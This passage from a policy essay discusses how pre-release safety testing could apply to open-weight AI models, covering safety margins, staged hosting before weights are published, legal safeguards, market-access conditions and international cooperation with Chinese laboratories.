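The testers would also have to allow for later improvements in the tools used with a model. A closed developer can test again when a better tool appears, and can change its service if the result is alarming. An open developer can't change weights that people have already downloaded, so it should need a wider safety margin. It could also host the model for a few months before publishing the weights and learn from how people try to misuse it. Users would miss some of the benefits of openness during the delay, but the developer would gain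 evidence that a laboratory test can't provide.

In the United States, a compulsory test that could block publication would need the same First Amendment safeguards as a licence. One of those safeguards, a short deadline for the decision, would also help with the queues Sacks describes.

### Developers who refuse

An American or European test would not bind a laboratory in China that published its weights there. MacCarthy suggests making compliance a condition of access to the US market for every model, open or closed. That would put more pressure on a company that sells a hosted service to Americans than on one that gives its weights away.

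An incentive might work better. Sam Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would set standards and make technology available to the countries and companies that follow them (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026)). The plan suits OpenAI's business, since OpenAI would presumably be one of the suppliers. Chinese laboratories might value access to advanced chips more than American models, but chips are what the US government is least willing to offer.

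Chinese developers may also adopt tests for their own reasons. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of releasing open weights. Moonshot let the American and British institutes test Kimi K3 before posting the weights. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because a pandemic would threaten China too. All of this is still voluntary, and a single laboratory that declined to take part could release the kind of model the others had held back.

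If that happened, strict US rules might only change which models people use. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would steer universities, start-ups and governments worldwide towards Chinese models. A test that let most models through would have a much smaller effect than a ban, but it could still drive users away if reviews were long or unpredictable.

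Chinese models with strong hacking abilities are already public, so withholding an American model of similar ability does little to help defenders. But if no developer has yet published a model that gives a beginner real help with a dangerous virus, a developer that finds this ability in testing and withholds the model keeps that help out of reach, at least until another developer publishes a similar one.
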